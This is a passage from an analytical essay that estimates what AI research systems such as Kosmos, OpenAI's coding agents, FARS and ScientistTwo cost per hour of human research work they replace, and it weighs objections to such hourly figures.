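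The three reproduced findings are firmer evidence because people actually did the work. But Kosmos started with data that scientists had collected and a question they had framed. In one case, it received measurements of brain chemicals from cooled mice and had to find which changes might explain why cooling protects the brain. Its analysis closely matched the unpublished human one, with nine of its top 15 chemicals also on the human list. The four months may include work that Kosmos didn't have to do, such as designing the study.

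Mitchener and colleagues also had experts check 102 statements from three reports, and 79.4% were accurate. The experts could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those based on the literature. Accuracy was lowest, at 57.9%, for statements that combined or interpreted evidence, which are the ones a scientist would most want to rely on. The percentages correspond to about 11 correct out of 19 for this group, so the 57.9% figure is imprecise.

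Someone therefore has to check each run. Three days of an expert's time at $50 an hour would cost $1,200, six times the price of the run. If the run replaces 700 hours of work, checking raises the cost per hour replaced from about 29 cents to $2.00. If it replaces 200 hours, the cost is $7.00 per hour, or $21 if a laboratory needs three runs, each checked, to get one useful set of findings. Kosmos can follow unpromising leads or find patterns that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and Rodriques and Hinds say they often run it several times on one objective.

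The $200 is also a price rather than a cost. Rodriques and Hinks describe it as heavily discounted and expect it to rise. Edison Scientific, which sells Kosmos, later offered 650 credits a month for $200. At the launch rate of 200 credits a run, that is about $62 a run for anyone who uses the full allowance.

Longer runs also seem to bring diminishing returns. By the scientists' estimates, the first five cycles of a run replaced about three months of work, and the next 15 replaced about three more. If each cycle costs the same, an hour of work replaced late in the run costs about three times as much as one replaced early. Rodriques and Hinks suspect that a long enough run would lose value because it becomes more likely to pursue spurious results.

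### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI's figures cover everyday research work rather than finished papers or reports. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, tracks how much the company's research staff use coding agents and how often the agents succeed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

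The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or 45.6 hours. Dividing $2,400 by 45.6 gives about $53 per agent-hour. That mixes a median with an average, and average spending must be higher because a few researchers spend so much. At least a tenth used $23,000 or more, and another four tenths used at least $2,400, so the average was at least

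0.1 × $23,000 + 0.4 × $2,400 = $3,260 a day.

An average agent-hour therefore cost at least $71 at list price, assuming both figures cover the same people and days. That is close to the $75 an hour assumed for a researcher. But an agent and a researcher may get very different amounts of work done in an hour, since an agent might finish a three-hour human task in ten minutes, or work all night and fail.

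Success rates can be used to estimate how many hours of human work each attempt replaces. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the typical task in that group takes three hours, each attempt replaces an average of 0.46 × 3 = 1.4 hours of work. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate was 35%, so if the typical task takes six hours, each attempt replaces 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 hours. Attempts at the longer tasks therefore replace more work on average, even though they fail more often.

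OpenAI's figures, as reported, don't include the cost of an attempt, so they can't be converted directly into a cost per researcher-hour. They can be used to calculate a break-even price, though. At $75 per researcher-hour, giving the agent a three-hour task saves money if the attempt costs less than $104, not counting human time. If the researcher spends half an hour describing the task and checking the result, that limit falls to $66.

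Half an hour may be optimistic. In an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. That report used a slightly different method, in which an AI classifier judged success and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the tasks aren't a random sample of research. Researchers may have become better at choosing, and OpenAI says its figures don't separate such changes from improvements in the agents. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so an average for research depends on the mix of tasks.

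A survey in the November report implies a much higher hourly cost. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of headcount. If a team of ten would accept that trade, six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, so the agents replace four people, or 32 hours of work a day. The agents cost $2,400 a day for each of the six people, which comes to $14,400 a day, or $450 per hour replaced.

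That is six times the assumed cost of a researcher, but it doesn't mean OpenAI is wasting money, because the company doesn't pay list price for its own models. If its computing cost were a tenth of list price, which is within the range of the outside estimate for its proof about fluid flow, the figure would be $45. Its researchers probably also cost far more than $75 an hour. People who don't pay for each token have little reason to limit themselves to tasks worth the list price. The survey answers were also hypothetical, and a manager might refuse to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output.

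Any hourly figure from this report will also soon be out of date. In the September report, median use was just over $600 a day in mid-August, with 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. By October, spending had quadrupled while running time had less than doubled, so the cost per agent-hour rose from about $24 to $53. OpenAI attributes the growth in spending partly to more expensive models and changes in how agents behave. The fourfold rise in two months fits the trend Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

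### Objections to an hourly figure

These conversions treat every paper as the same amount of research, but papers vary in how much they contain. A researcher can publish one project as a single long paper or as three short ones, and a pipeline can do the same at almost no cost. If every paper counted as 300 hours, splitting each FARS project into three papers would cut the apparent hourly cost by two thirds without producing any more research.

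Estimating the human hours for a particular result avoids much of this problem. Google's ScientistTwo comes closest to making this possible, because each of its papers has a human original of about the same quality. At $4,700 per successful project, the cost per researcher-hour is $47 if equal work takes a researcher 100 hours, $16 if it takes 300 and $5 if it takes 1,000. Someone could ask the original authors how long they took, but part of their time went into finding the problem and choosing the datasets, both of which ScientistTwo was given. If that part was half of a 300-hour project, the system replaced 150 hours of work at $31 per hour.

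A more serious objection is that generating a paper saves no researcher time if no one would have written it. Adjusting for the pass rate excludes bad papers, but not competent papers that no one wanted. If a quarter of FARS's acceptable papers answer questions that someone would otherwise have worked on, the cost per hour replaced is four times as high, $131 instead of $33 at the middle standard.

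One reply is Analemma's case for publishing negative results. A reliable negative result might save another laboratory a month, even if nobody had planned to write it up, but researcher-hours don't measure that value.

Even when agents save people time, the saving may not lead to more papers. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomized trial that gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code for two months. After six months, they had started 14% more data-based projects than a control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Another part of the work, such as writing, interpretation or discussion with coauthors, may have limited their output.

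The trial doesn't settle the question, because six months is a short time to finish a social-science paper and the offer of free access changed behaviour only modestly. For example, 42% of the group with access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents did produce more than those who hadn't, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

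Some evidence from AI companies suggests that saved hours do lead to results. According to The Rundown AI, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's performance on benchmarks was improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR had no control group, and progress on benchmarks, which consist of clearly defined tasks, may be easier to speed up than research with vaguer goals.

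Finally, an average hides rare, very good results. A pipeline that produces 999 useless papers and one important discovery may be worth running, even though its average cost per acceptable paper is very high. Human research is similarly uneven, and people don't usually judge a laboratory only by its average paper.

Whether this argument helps a particular pipeline depends on how often it produces strong results and what it costs to find them. A FARS paper costs $1,120 to write and about $300 to review, so if one paper in 1,000 were strong, each strong paper would cost $1.42 million. No reviewer gave any of the 140 FARS papers a rating of 8 or more. By the rule of three, the rate of such papers is below about 2.1% and could be zero, so each would cost at least $52,000, not counting review.

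Finding the strong results can require experts, who are scarce. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A sign error can take an expert hours to find, and readers have to check the correct manuscripts for one too.

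The formula doesn't work for the very best results. OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow might have cost a customer as much as $10 million. Dividing that by human hours requires knowing how long people would have taken to find the proof, and no one had found it. At $75 an hour, $10 million pays for about 133,000 hours, or 64 people working for a year, but whether 64 mathematicians would have found the proof in that time is a matter of opinion.
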